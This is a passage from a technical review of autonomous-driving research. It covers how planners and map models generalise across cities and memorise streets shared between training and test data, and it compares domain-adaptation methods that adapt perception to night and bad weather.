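Here mAP is average precision averaged over object types. The detection scores are all low compared with the 41.8 that SparseDrive, another model, reaches on the usual nuScenes test, so the ratio between the cities may not hold for a stronger detector. The model trained on both cities also had an advantage because it trained on more frames (28,130 against 12,435) and its training data included Boston, where the test took place.

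To make the artificial images, Qian and colleagues took the lane lines and object positions from a Singapore recording and had a generative network draw a new scene around them. A second network described unlabelled Boston footage in words, and those descriptions set the buildings, vegetation and light. The original labels stay valid because the lane lines and objects keep their positions. The images closed nearly half the gap in detection but less than a quarter of the gap in labelling the surroundings. This difference is plausible because the images had Boston's appearance but kept Singapore's road layout. Some of the gain came from having more images, since detection still rose from 10.2 to 11.2 when the descriptions were of Singapore instead of Boston.

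Planning also gets worse in the other direction, from Boston to Singapore. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, after training it on Boston alone. Its plans were on average 0.61 m from the human's path in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 m from it in three districts of Singapore. The rate of planned collisions rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Methods that adapt a policy to its new city, such as those in *RoCA* (2025) and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), can recover part of this kind of loss.

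Boston and Singapore differ in climate, buildings and driving side, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) proposes a wider test for vision-language models. One part trains them only on data from countries that drive on the right and tests them on countries that drive on the left. Another trains them only on data from China and tests them on Europe, Japan and Korea, and the United States.

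### Streets shared by training and test data

SparseDrive's 0.61 m in Boston may itself be too favourable, because most nuScenes test streets also appear in the training data. Researchers first measured the effect of this overlap in online mapping, where a model uses the car's current sensor readings to draw the lane lines, kerbs and pedestrian crossings around it. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the ground within 30 m of the car in the training drives and the validation drives, which most map researchers use for testing. About 85% of the validation area in nuScenes also appeared in training, compared with 54% in Argoverse 2, a newer dataset from six American cities.

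The datasets' makers had divided the drives with object detection in mind. Yuan and colleagues argue that overlap does little harm there, because the cars and pedestrians on a street differ from one visit to the next. But the kerbs and lane lines stay where they are, so a mapping model can learn to recognize a street and recall its map. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained and tested three models on drives with little or no overlap. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, did the same for several models with a division of their own. These are mAP scores for the drawn lines:

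| Map model | nuScenes, usual test | nuScenes, new streets | Argoverse 2, usual test | Argoverse 2, new streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 40.9 | 18.0 | 30.2 | 25.7 |
| MapTR | 48.7 | 20.9 | 47.5 | 40.2 |
| StreamMapNet | 62.9 | 33.9 | 57.7 | 51.2 |
| MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 65.3 | 55.2 |

The first three rows come from Yuan and colleagues, whose Argoverse 2 test covers a larger area around the car, and the last comes from Lilja and colleagues. On nuScenes, the models lost between 46% and 64% of their scores. Lilja and colleagues also show MapTR relying on memorized streets. It drew a side road that no camera could see and a lane line hidden behind trucks and barriers. It uses images from a single moment, so it can't have seen them earlier in the drive. After training on other streets, it drew neither.

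The losses were much smaller on Argoverse 2. Yuan and colleagues point to its sharper cameras and its six cities, which give a model more kinds of street to learn from. Argoverse 2 also had less overlap to begin with, so a model could gain less from memory.

Lilja and colleagues also tested models in cities missing from the training data. MapTRv2 averaged 45.5 across three such tests on Argoverse 2. This was about 10 points below its score on new streets in familiar cities, which was about 10 points below its usual score. On nuScenes it averaged 21.4, only 5 points below its score on new streets. But the nuScenes tests always kept Boston and at least one Singapore district in the training data, so they tested a new district more than a new city.

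The overlap can also mislead researchers who are choosing between designs. The models ranked in largely the same order on new streets, but some components no longer helped. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as well had raised its nuScenes score by about 3 points on the usual test, but Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain on new streets. *PredMapNet* (2026) still attributes part of its score of 76.9 on the old nuScenes division to depth training, and tested its components there. It also reports overall results on the newer divisions, as does *MapLightning* (2026).

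### What shared streets do to planning scores

Remembering a street might matter less on benchmarks such as NAVSIM, which score only the planned path. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They re-split the data so that each neighbourhood of Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore belongs to only one of the training, validation and test sets. This geographic split reduced that share to 0.2%. All four cities still appear in training, so the split tests models on new streets in familiar cities.

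They trained four planners on each division. DiffusionDrive and LTF were also tested in the Check-Up, though here DiffusionDrive used lidar as well as cameras. DrivoR uses four cameras and is one of the highest-scoring models on NAVSIM. Ego-MLP plans only from the car's recent motion and route command, so it can't recognize a street.

The two versions of each model scored similarly on their own test sets. With the geographic split, the models with sensors lost 0.3 to 2.1 points of PDMS, and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. But the two test sets contain different scenes, and Ego-MLP's gain suggests that the new set is easier. So Poh and colleagues also compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. Only the version trained on the original split could have trained on other drives down the same streets.

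| Planner | Original split | Geographic split | Gap | Gap where a training drive had passed | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP's 1.5-point loss is a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the different mix of training scenes rather than from memory. The other planners lost at least twice as much.

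The last two columns are the best evidence that the planners memorize places. Poh and colleagues divided the 7,941 scenes by whether a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 m in the same direction. In the 6,769 scenes where one had, DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points higher if it had trained on the original split. In the other 1,172 scenes it scored 0.7 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.9, so training on the original split helped little or not at all on other streets. DiffusionDrive gained about 7 points on scenes in its own training data, so having trained on the same street helped almost as much as having trained on the scene itself.

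LTF's gap of −2.8 means the geographic version did better on streets without a training drive. Poh and colleagues traced this to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Without those drives, the gap is −0.2.

The two groups of scenes also differ in other ways. For example, 739 of the 1,172 scenes without a training drive are in Singapore. But the pattern holds for DiffusionDrive within single cities. In Singapore, its gap was 6.5 points on familiar streets and 0.4 on the others, and in Pittsburgh it was 16.1 and 2.7. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the result for DiffusionDrive or LTF. Poh and colleagues trained each of these two models three times on each split, and the gap was positive in all 18 pairings of a run on one split with a run of the same model on the other. They trained DrivoR and Ego-MLP only once on each split.

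#### Failures on unfamiliar streets

Most of the loss came from plans that scored zero. Their share rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. In the remaining scenes, no planner's average fell by more than 1.4 points. Leaving the road by more than half a metre accounted for almost half of DiffusionDrive's gap, while DrivoR's gap came mostly from smaller departures.

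PDMS gives zero to any plan that leaves the drivable area, so a small error can lower the score sharply. On a narrow Pittsburgh road with a slight bend, planners trained on the geographic split steered a few decimetres further left than those trained on the original split. They scored 0, while the original versions scored 98. The 3.4 to 6.1 points therefore measure how often a plan crosses a threshold more than how much the driving gets worse. On a real road, crossing the edge by a few decimetres might mean clipping a kerb, or it might have no effect.

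#### Maps of ground that no camera sees

DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map of their surroundings, which shows directly what they have memorised. About 65% of the mapped ground was outside the cameras' view or hidden behind something. The original DiffusionDrive mapped the road about as accurately on this hidden ground as on visible ground (an overlap of 0.654 against 0.659), and it mapped lane centre lines slightly better on hidden ground (0.354 against 0.324). With the geographic split, its overlap for hidden lane centre lines was 0.097.

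Poh and colleagues then trained both planners without the map task, to test whether that task was causing them to memorize streets. DiffusionDrive's gap hardly changed, going from 5.6 to 5.5 points, and LTF's widened from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a map task, still lost 3.4 points. The planners evidently learn to recognize streets even without the map task.

Memorizing streets can help a car that will only ever drive on them, and a company that operates in one district might want its cars to do so. But the memorized layout can be wrong. In one scene, the cameras showed drivable ground that was missing from the recorded map. Planners trained on that street also left it out, while planners not trained there included it. If a street's layout has changed since the training drives, memorization could cause the same error with worse consequences.

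#### The same test on nuScenes

SparseDrive's performance dropped more than the NAVSIM planners' did when Poh and colleagues trained and tested it on Lilja and colleagues' division of nuScenes. Its map score fell from 55.1 to 22.3 and its object detection score from 41.8 to 32.8. Its average distance from the human path rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m, and its planned collisions from 0.08% to 0.79%. The lower detection score suggests that overlap between training and test places may help even with object detection, although the two test sets contain different scenes and one may be harder.

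The increase to 0.76 m came from new streets in familiar cities. Training on Boston alone and testing in Singapore gave 1.06 to 1.32 m, as described above. The scenes differ, but the order is what one would expect if a new country reduces performance further than new streets alone.

### Planning from memory

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how well a planner could do on NAVSIM without seeing the current scene. They built MemoryDrivoR, which has DrivoR's planner but no camera input from the test scene. Before the test, DrivoR's vision network processes the images from the training drives, and the system stores the resulting features with the car's position and heading. During the test, MemoryDrivoR retrieves up to ten stored moments within 20 m of its position, each from a different drive. A small network compresses them, and the planner uses them in place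 of camera features. The planner also receives the car's current speed, acceleration and route command. It has no information about where other cars and pedestrians are now, except what the car's own motion suggests.

| Input to the planner | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Car's own motion only | 72.9 |
| Motion and a detailed map | 86.6 |
| Motion and memories of past drives | 91.1 |
| Motion and current camera images | 93.7 |

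The score is 2.6 points lower with memories than with cameras, and a single stored moment is enough to reach 89.8. The human drivers' recorded paths score 94.8. Scores are higher with memories than with the detailed map, perhaps because memories also record how crowded a place tends to be.

Löwens and colleagues attribute this partly to the short test, since a NAVSIM plan lasts only four seconds. If the human driver was already braking for a red light when the scene began, MemoryDrivoR can infer the light from the car's speed and acceleration and from its memory of a junction ahead. It also drives cautiously, especially where traffic is usually dense. It made less progress than DrivoR (86.0 against 90.0 on that part of the score) but had few collisions. The result fits the Check-Up's finding that the six policies' plans rarely avoided a pedestrian. A planner can score high on these scenes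 while taking little account of other road users.

Memories were much less useful in tests that ran for longer or added new hazards. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop CARLA benchmark, MemoryDrivoR's driving score was 34.7, compared with 61.0 for DrivoR. Each route there starts from a standstill, so the starting speed gives the planner no information. On RealEngine, which redraws real scenes and lets the planner drive through them, MemoryDrivoR and DrivoR scored about the same in open-loop tests (87.1 and 86.6), but MemoryDrivoR scored lower in closed-loop ones (72.3 and 88.2). After the first closed-loop step, MemoryDrivoR has to rely on the results of its own driving instead of the human's recorded motion. When the simulator inserted extra cars, MemoryDrivoR scored 28.1 and DrivoR scored 53.8.

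Drive length alone doesn't explain the difference. On HUGSIM, where closed-loop drives last up to 56 seconds but mostly follow straight roads, MemoryDrivoR scored 32.2 and DrivoR scored 36.4. A test has to include situations that require a reaction.

MemoryDrivoR shows that knowledge of a place is nearly enough for NAVSIM, but it doesn't show where an ordinary planner gets that knowledge. DrivoR should manage on unfamiliar streets if it reads the road layout from its cameras during the test, but do worse there if it stored the layout in its weights during training.

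### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

To test whether DrivoR relied on memorized geography, Löwens and colleagues retrained it without any drives from Pittsburgh and tested it only there. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar test on Bench2Drive, they removed two of the twelve simulated towns from training and tested DrivoR in those two. Its driving score was 61.2, compared with 61.0 before. They concluded that memorized geography was unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's performance.

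The Pittsburgh scores are much lower than the PDMS figures above because they come from the second version of NAVSIM, which uses harder scenes and a stricter score, EPDMS. EPDMS adds terms for keeping in lane, obeying traffic lights and driving in the right direction. In the test's first stage, the model plans from a recorded frame. In the second, it plans from computer-generated images of the view from other positions near the recorded path, which tests how well it drives after a deviation.

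Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes alone. They removed Pittsburgh from the original training data and trained DiffusionDrive, LTF and Ego-MLP, but not DrivoR. These are the scores on Pittsburgh scenes:

| Planner | Test | With Pittsburgh in training | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | NAVSIM 2, both stages (EPDMS) | 39.0 | 42.7 | +3.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | NAVSIM 2, recorded stage only (EPDMS) | 68.3 | 48.9 | −19.4 |
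| LTF | NAVSIM 2, recorded stage only (EPDMS) | 62.3 | 46.4 | −15.9 |
| Ego-MLP | NAVSIM 2, recorded stage only (EPDMS) | 38.1 | 35.2 | −2.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | NAVSIM 1 (PDMS) | 85.8 | 75.0 | −10.8 |
| LTF | NAVSIM 1 (PDMS) | 79.4 | 68.8 | −10.6 |
| Ego-MLP | NAVSIM 1 (PDMS) | 55.4 | 52.1 | −3.3 |

On NAVSIM 1, removing Pittsburgh from the training data changed scores in the other three cities by less than one point, so the loss isn't a general effect of having less data.

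The two experiments differ in the model, the stage and the number of runs, and each difference could explain part of the disagreement. DrivoR may rely less on memory than DiffusionDrive and LTF do, since it lost the least of the three in the table of gaps above. But on recorded scenes in the first version of NAVSIM, training on the geographic split lowered its score by 9.1 points on Pittsburgh streets that a training drive had passed, compared with 1.4 on other Pittsburgh streets. A difference between models therefore can't easily account for the whole disagreement.

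Harder scenes are not the explanation either, because the loss for DiffusionDrive and LTF was larger on the recorded scenes of NAVSIM 2 than on those of NAVSIM 1. The redrawn images are therefore a likely cause. A planner that has memorized a street may recognize it only from the usual viewpoint, and a redrawn image also looks a little artificial. MemoryDrivoR did well in the redrawn stage, so knowledge of the place is useful there. But it receives its exact position and looks up the right memories, whereas DrivoR would have to recognize the street from the image.

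Chance may also have contributed. The recorded stage includes only 174 Pittsburgh scenes, from 19 drives, and Löwens and colleagues report one score for each version of DrivoR. When Poh and colleagues paired different training runs of LTF on NAVSIM 1, its loss in Pittsburgh ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points. Variation that large could produce a 3.7-point rise without any real change, but it would be less likely to hide a loss of ten points or more. The two studies may also have used different training data. Löwens and colleagues say that about 80% of theirs remained after they removed Pittsburgh, while Poh and colleagues kept about 91%.

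There is good evidence that planners use remembered streets on recorded scenes, but the importance of memory on redrawn scenes is still an open question. Training DrivoR several times without Pittsburgh and reporting its scores on recorded and redrawn scenes separately would settle it, but nobody has published that experiment. LTF could also run on both kinds of scene. DiffusionDrive couldn't, because the redrawn scenes have no lidar data.

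### Variety against volume

If planners and map models memorize streets, more driving on the same streets should add little in new places. Lilja and colleagues tested this for map models using nuScenes. Most researchers train on its two labelled frames per second, but the dataset also gives the car's position for the frames in between, which is enough to make map labels for them. Training MapTRv2 on about four times as many frames raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the usual test but by at most 0.7 on new streets. The extra frames mostly showed the same kerbs from slightly different positions. In the CARLA tests, training CILRS on ten times as much driving in one town even lowered its success in another.

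Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, tested variety more directly, but with a model that does not drive. The model receives the positions, speeds and headings of up to 21 road users, and no images. It uses the first 30 time steps of a scene to predict an internal summary of the next 20, and the error in that prediction is called its surprise. Jaiswal trained versions of the model on different mixtures of two collections of recorded drives, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, and measured their average surprise on Argoverse 2 scenes kept out of training.

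| Training data | Scenarios | Average surprise (lower is better) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan only | 63,000 | 0.273 | 3 |
| Both, mixed | 63,000 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 only | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| Both, all data | 263,000 | 0.236 | 3 |

At equal size, the mixture reduced surprise by 16.5%. It also outperformed a dataset three times as large drawn only from Argoverse 2, and Jaiswal concludes that the variety of places in the data matters more than the amount of data.

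The comparison at equal size is weaker evidence than it looks. The mixture is a random sample of all 263,000 scenarios, so about three quarters of it should be training drives from Argoverse 2, the dataset used for the test. The model trained only on nuPlan had no training drives from Argoverse 2. The mixture may therefore have won because it resembled the test rather than because it was varied. Jaiswal also defines geography loosely, counting nuPlan as one geography although it covers Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, which include two countries and both driving sides.

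The mixture's advantage over 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios is the more interesting result, because familiarity with the dataset can't explain it. But it depends on a single training run that became unstable after about 30 rounds, and Jaiswal treats it as a reference point, not a firm finding. He suggests a lower learning rate would probably have given a more stable result.

Low surprise also doesn't necessarily mean good driving. Each version of the model learns its own internal summaries, so one version could have lower surprise than another because its summaries contain less detail and are easier to predict. Jaiswal acknowledges that the effects on planning, on detection and on models that use camera or lidar data are untested. A more convincing experiment would train planners on equal amounts of driving from one city and from several, and test them in a city absent from their training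 data.

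## Experiments on adapting perception to night and bad weather

Networks trained on clear days do much worse on ACDC's images of fog, rain, snow and night. Developers can usually record video in such conditions, but labelling it is expensive. Most work on adapting perception, the part of a system that finds objects and labels the scene, therefore tries to learn from unlabelled video.

The methods differ in whether they transfer images, features, labels or the weights of a pretrained network from the labelled daytime data. Several of the tests below use ACDC's clear daytime images as the source. These images had no labels in 2021 but are now labelled, so researchers can train on the clear drives and test in bad conditions without also changing the city.

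### Images: turning day into night and keeping the labels

A developer who lacks night images can make them by using a translation network to redraw labelled daytime photographs as if they had been taken at night. The perception network then trains on the redrawn images with the original labels. This works only if the translation keeps every object in place, so that the pixels that showed a pedestrian in the daytime photograph still show that pedestrian in the night version.

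Training a translator would be easy with photographs of the same scene by day and by night, but traffic never repeats itself exactly. CycleGAN (2017) avoids the need for matched pairs. As Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Perception*, describe the method, it trains four networks together:

1. A generator G turns day images into night images, and a generator F turns night images into day images.
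2. For each of the two domains, a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones.
3. Training changes the generators so that the discriminators make more mistakes.
4. A cycle loss penalises any difference between a day image x and F(G(x)), the result of translating it to night and back. The same rule applies to night images.

The developer then runs G over the labelled day images. The discriminators push the output to look like night, and the cycle loss is supposed to preserve the content, but neither checks individual objects. Alam, Singh and Bazilinskyy warn in *A Survey of Day-Night Illumination Domain Translation for Outdoor Vision* that a translator can satisfy the cycle loss and still change an object's outline or remove a small road user. Label shift makes this more likely. If the real night images show fewer pedestrians than the day images, a generator that deletes some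 pedestrians matches the night images better.

Translation can also turn the car's night images into day images before a daytime network processes them. Alam and colleagues explain that this is harder than translating day into night because darkness removes information, so one night image is consistent with many daytime scenes and the translator has to choose one. This fits the earlier result on Dark Zurich, where translating night into day sharply lowered a network's score. A translator that works frame by frame can also make colours and edges flicker, which disturbs any later step that tracks objects.

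#### The Bosch pipeline

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, solved the problem of matched pairs with a simulator. All three work for Bosch. Their full pipeline has six steps:

1. Simulate a drive in CARLA in clear weather, then replay it in fog, rain and darkness with every car and pedestrian in the same place.
2. Redraw the simulated images with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in stages. This makes them look more like photographs and adds snow, which CARLA lacks.
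3. Blend each redrawn image with the simulated one it came from.
4. Train a translator on the matched pairs, replacing 10% of the simulated clear images with real ones.
5. Run the translator on real, labelled photographs from ACDC's clear drives to produce fog, rain, snow and night versions.
6. Train the perception network on the originals and the translated versions together.

The blending step limits the effect of objects that diffusion models invent, especially in dense traffic. Each blended pixel is w times the diffusion image plus (1 − w) times the simulated image, where w depends on the type of object. Cyclists get a low w because the diffusion model draws them badly. With w = 0.2, a pixel with brightness 200 in the diffusion image and 100 in the simulated one becomes 120, so the blended cyclist looks mostly like the simulator's.

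Shapiro and colleagues report relative gains in semantic segmentation of 1.85% over all of ACDC's validation images and 4.62% at night. The mIoU rose from 75.1 to 76.5 overall and from 57.8 to 60.5 at night. The team repeated each experiment ten times, so the gains are unlikely to come from chance in training.

It is less clear that the generated images caused the improvement. Ordinary image edits, such as changes in brightness, colour and blur, alone raised the night score to 60.6, and the final training mixture included the edited images. Much of the overall gain also came from clear weather, where the score rose from 78.6 to 81.7. On bad-weather and night images combined, it rose only from 75.1 to 75.5.

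The diffusion step did not improve object detection. The full pipeline reached an average precision of 32.2 or 32.3, depending on the diffusion model, while a version without diffusion reached 33.0 and the ordinary edits 32.5. When Shapiro and colleagues skipped the translator and trained a detector directly on simulated images, it scored 29.9, and adding images from their main diffusion model lowered that to 20.6. They describe the method as needing no real images of bad conditions, though it does use 20 unlabelled photographs of each condition to match the colours.

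### Features: adversarial alignment

Alignment leaves the images alone and works on the network's internal features. The adversarial kind trains the network against an opponent. Let F be the part of the network that computes features, C the part that turns them into labels, and D a domain classifier that guesses from the features whether an image shows day or night. The objective is

min over F and C, max over D, of L_task(F, C) − γ·L_dom(F, D).

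L_task is the labelling error on daytime images, L_dom is the domain classifier's error, and γ sets the weight given to alignment. Because L_dom is subtracted, maximising over D makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible, while minimising over F makes it fail.

A device called the gradient reversal layer handles both goals in a single pass:

1. Labelled day images and unlabelled night images go through F.
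2. C labels the day features, which gives L_task.
3. D classifies both sets of features, which gives L_dom.
4. On the way back, D receives the ordinary gradient of L_dom. Between D and F sits a layer that changes nothing on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −γ on the backward pass.

Each weight in F therefore moves against the combined slope g_task − γ·g_dom, where g_task and g_dom are the slopes of the task loss and the domain loss with respect to that weight. With g_task = 0.5, g_dom = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the combined slope is 0.47, so the weight still moves in the direction that improves labelling. With γ = 2 the slope is −0.1, so the weight moves the other way, which makes the labels worse but the domain harder to detect. Some methods replace the domain classifier with a penalty on a fixed measure of distance, such as the gap between the average day and night features after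 a chosen transformation.

Alignment assumes that similar features have similar meanings, and the theory described earlier shows how that assumption can fail. Liu and colleagues add that, in practice, gradient reversal may be too weak for complicated scenes and adversarial training may never converge.

Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, tested two well-known alignment methods for adapting networks from ACDC's clear images to each bad condition. AdaptSegNet aligns features and predicted label maps, and ADVENT aligns maps of how uncertain the network is at each pixel. Both had small effects on ResNet-101, an older convolutional network. AdaptSegNet raised the night score from 32.4 to 35.8 and ADVENT raised it to 34.1, but they lowered the fog score from 65.2 to 64.4 and 64.1, respectively.

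### Labels: self-training

Self-training uses the network's own predictions as labels for the target images. The simplest version, as Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, set it out, has three steps. Train a network on labelled source images, freeze it and let it label the target images, then train a new network on both sets. (UDA in their title is unsupervised domain adaptation, and a VFM is a vision foundation model.)

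These pseudo-labels help only if the first network is right often enough in the target domain, because the new network also learns the first one's mistakes. The two most effective ways to limit these errors have been to move toward the target domain in small steps and to keep revising the labels during training.

#### Small steps through twilight

Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Dark Model Adaptation*, took the small steps literally. They filmed five drives of about two hours in Swiss cities, from daylight to full night, and sorted the frames by the height of the sun into day, three stages of twilight and night. The stages are civil, nautical and astronomical twilight, in order of increasing darkness. Their method runs as follows:

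1. Train a network on labelled daytime images.
2. Use it to label the civil twilight frames.
3. Train a copy of it on the daytime images and those newly labelled frames.
4. Use the copy to label the nautical twilight frames, and train the next copy on everything so far.
5. Do the same with astronomical twilight, and run the last network on night images.

The method assumes that each network is reliable on images slightly darker than its training images. The training mixture always includes the true daytime labels to counterbalance mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

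On 50 labelled night images, the original RefineNet scored 35.2. It scored 38.6 after adapting to civil twilight, 39.9 after nautical twilight and 41.6 after astronomical twilight, without training on any night images. When the daytime network labelled all the twilight frames at once, the score reached only 39.1, so about 2.5 of the 6.4 points came from adapting in stages. The test set is small and hand-picked, and scoring ignores pixels too dark for the annotators to identify with certainty.

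#### The slowly averaged teacher

Later methods revise the pseudo-labels continuously. They keep two copies of the network, a student that learns in the ordinary way and a teacher that produces the labels. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · student,

with α just below 1. Averaging smooths out the student's step-to-step swings, so the labels change slowly. Many methods also weight the loss on each target image by q, the share of its pixels on which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold.

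A toy network with a single weight w illustrates one update. A night pixel is either road or pavement, and the network gives road a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Suppose the teacher has w = 3, a probability of 95%, and the student has w = 0.4, or 60%. (A real teacher and student are usually closer.) Suppose also that the teacher is confident on 70% of the image, so q = 0.7.

1. The teacher's pseudo-label for the pixel is road.
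2. The student's loss is −0.7 × ln 0.60 = 0.36.
3. The slope of that loss with respect to w is 0.7 × (0.60 − 1) = −0.28.
4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's w rises to 0.54, and its probability of road to 63%.
5. With α = 0.99, the teacher's w becomes 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0.54 = 2.975, and its probability stays at 95%.

Training on a pixel the teacher labels as road improves the student if the label is right, but if the pixel is pavement, the student gets worse and the teacher will give the same wrong label next time. Only the labelled daytime images in each batch counteract this. Because the weight q applies to the whole image, pixels the teacher is unsure about count as much as any others. The teacher's confident errors do the most harm, and ACDC showed that a network's confidence is a poor guide to what it can identify in the dark.

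#### DAFormer and its successors

DAFormer (2022) kept the averaged teacher but replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, MiT-B5, trained more often on images that contain rare classes, and penalised the student when its features drifted from those it had learned on ImageNet. MIC (2023) builds on DAFormer by hiding patches of the target image from the student, which must still reproduce the teacher's labels for the whole image. This trains the network to use context, for instance to infer a pavement from the road and the house on either side of it.

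In Schwonberg and colleagues' tests, MiT-B5 scored 36.4 at night without adaptation, 47.1 with DAFormer and 53.5 with MIC. Part of MIC's lead may come from resolution, since it trained on image crops twice as wide and twice as high as DAFormer's. In rain, however, DAFormer lowered the score from 63.6 to 59.2.

### Alignment and self-training together: UniDA3D

*UniDA3D* (Wu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for 3D object detection, in which a network locates cars and people in space from six cameras around the car. It builds on StreamPETR, a detector that represents each possible object by a list of numbers called a query. UniDA3D averages the queries for each class and uses gradient reversal to align the averages between domains, so a dark or foggy background has less influence than if the whole image were aligned. An averaged teacher supplies pseudo-labels, using only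 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9.

The night, rain and fog in this experiment are all generated. Wu and colleagues translated nuScenes images to night with a network, added fog with a scattering formula like the one given earlier, and drew blurred streaks for rain. They treated the results as unlabelled because translation can distort an object so much that its original label no longer fits. Shapiro and colleagues instead kept the labels.

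On the generated night images, self-training and alignment together raised average precision from 26.8 to 45.0, a larger gain than any above. Self-training alone reached 40.9 and alignment alone 41.9. Wu and colleagues call the gains additive, but the methods add 14.1 and 15.1 points separately and only 18.2 together, so they largely fix the same errors. The score rose from 34.3 to 45.3 on generated rain and from 41.5 to 46.9 on generated fog.

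The averaging speed mattered more than the confidence threshold. With self-training alone, the night score was about 41 for α = 0.9 and α = 0.99 but 33.4 for α = 0.999. If the student stopped changing, the teacher would cover half the distance to it in about 70 steps at 0.99 and about 700 at 0.999, so a very slow teacher keeps producing labels based on an outdated version of the student. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 reduced the score by less than one point.

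The test is easier than a real night in two ways. The same generators made the training and test images, so the detector could adapt to peculiarities of the generated images as well as to darkness. Each unlabelled night image is also a night version of a labelled day image, so the detector learns the true positions of the same cars from the daytime version. A developer with real night video would not have labelled daytime versions of the same scenes. nuScenes also contains some real drives at night and in rain, but Wu and colleagues report no separate scores on them.

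### Weights: starting from a foundation model

The networks in the earliest of these experiments were pretrained on ImageNet. A developer can now start from a foundation model instead and keep its weights frozen, train small added layers around them, or retrain the whole network with very small updates. In the VISTA driving tests, frozen foundation-model features brought the largest gains. For perception, the question is whether adaptation still helps a model that starts from such features.

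The table gives mIoU on ACDC's validation images, by condition. The first three groups come from Schwonberg and colleagues, who trained on ACDC's clear images. The last comes from Shapiro and colleagues, whose network, Rein, was also trained on Cityscapes. Rein keeps a foundation model frozen and trains small adapters inside it. EVA02-L is a foundation model pretrained on images with captions, and DACS is a self-training method that pastes parts of labelled images into unlabelled ones. Rein's averages are unweighted means over the four conditions.

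| Network | Adaptation | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | none | 65.2 | 51.9 | 52.8 | 32.4 | 50.6 |
| ResNet-101 | AdaptSegNet | 64.4 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 35.8 | 52.6 |
| ResNet-101 | DACS | 68.0 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 37.8 | 55.7 |
| MiT-B5 | none | 70.9 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 36.4 | 58.1 |
| MiT-B5 | DAFormer | 73.5 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 47.1 | 61.1 |
| MiT-B5 | MIC | 79.6 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 68.4 |
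| EVA02-L | none | 81.4 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 59.0 | 72.5 |
| EVA02-L | AdaptSegNet | 81.2 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 71.5 |
| EVA02-L | DAFormer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 53.9 | 69.2 |
| EVA02-L | DACS | 82.6 | 75.6 | 77.7 | 57.6 | 73.4 |
| Rein (2025) | none | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 74.2 |
| Rein (2025) | edited images | 83.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 60.6 | 75.3 |
| Rein (2025) | edited and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 | 75.2 |
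| Rein (2025) | real labelled images of all conditions | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.1 |

Changing the starting weights raised scores more than any adaptation method did. At night, MIC added 17 points to MiT-B5, but EVA02-L scored 5.5 points higher still without adaptation. Every adaptation method Schwonberg and colleagues tried on EVA02-L lowered its night score, including ADVENT (54.0, not in the table). Only DACS improved its average over the four conditions, by about one point.

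For DAFormer, they suspect the penalty that ties the student to its ImageNet features. This penalty was five to ten times as large with EVA02-L, which learned from captions instead, as with MiT-B5, so training may have been pulling good features towards worse ones. They left every method's settings as published and did not combine MIC with EVA02-L, so a better match between method and network might still help at night.

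The Rein rows give a rough upper limit on the remaining gain. Training on real, labelled images of every condition raised the night score by only 4.3 points, and ordinary image edits achieved 2.8 points of that gain. Even with the real labels, the night score of 62.1 is well below the 78.8 that the same network reaches in clear weather. Some of that gap must come from information missing from the dark images. The rest may come from a shortage of examples, since ACDC has only about 400 labelled night images for training.

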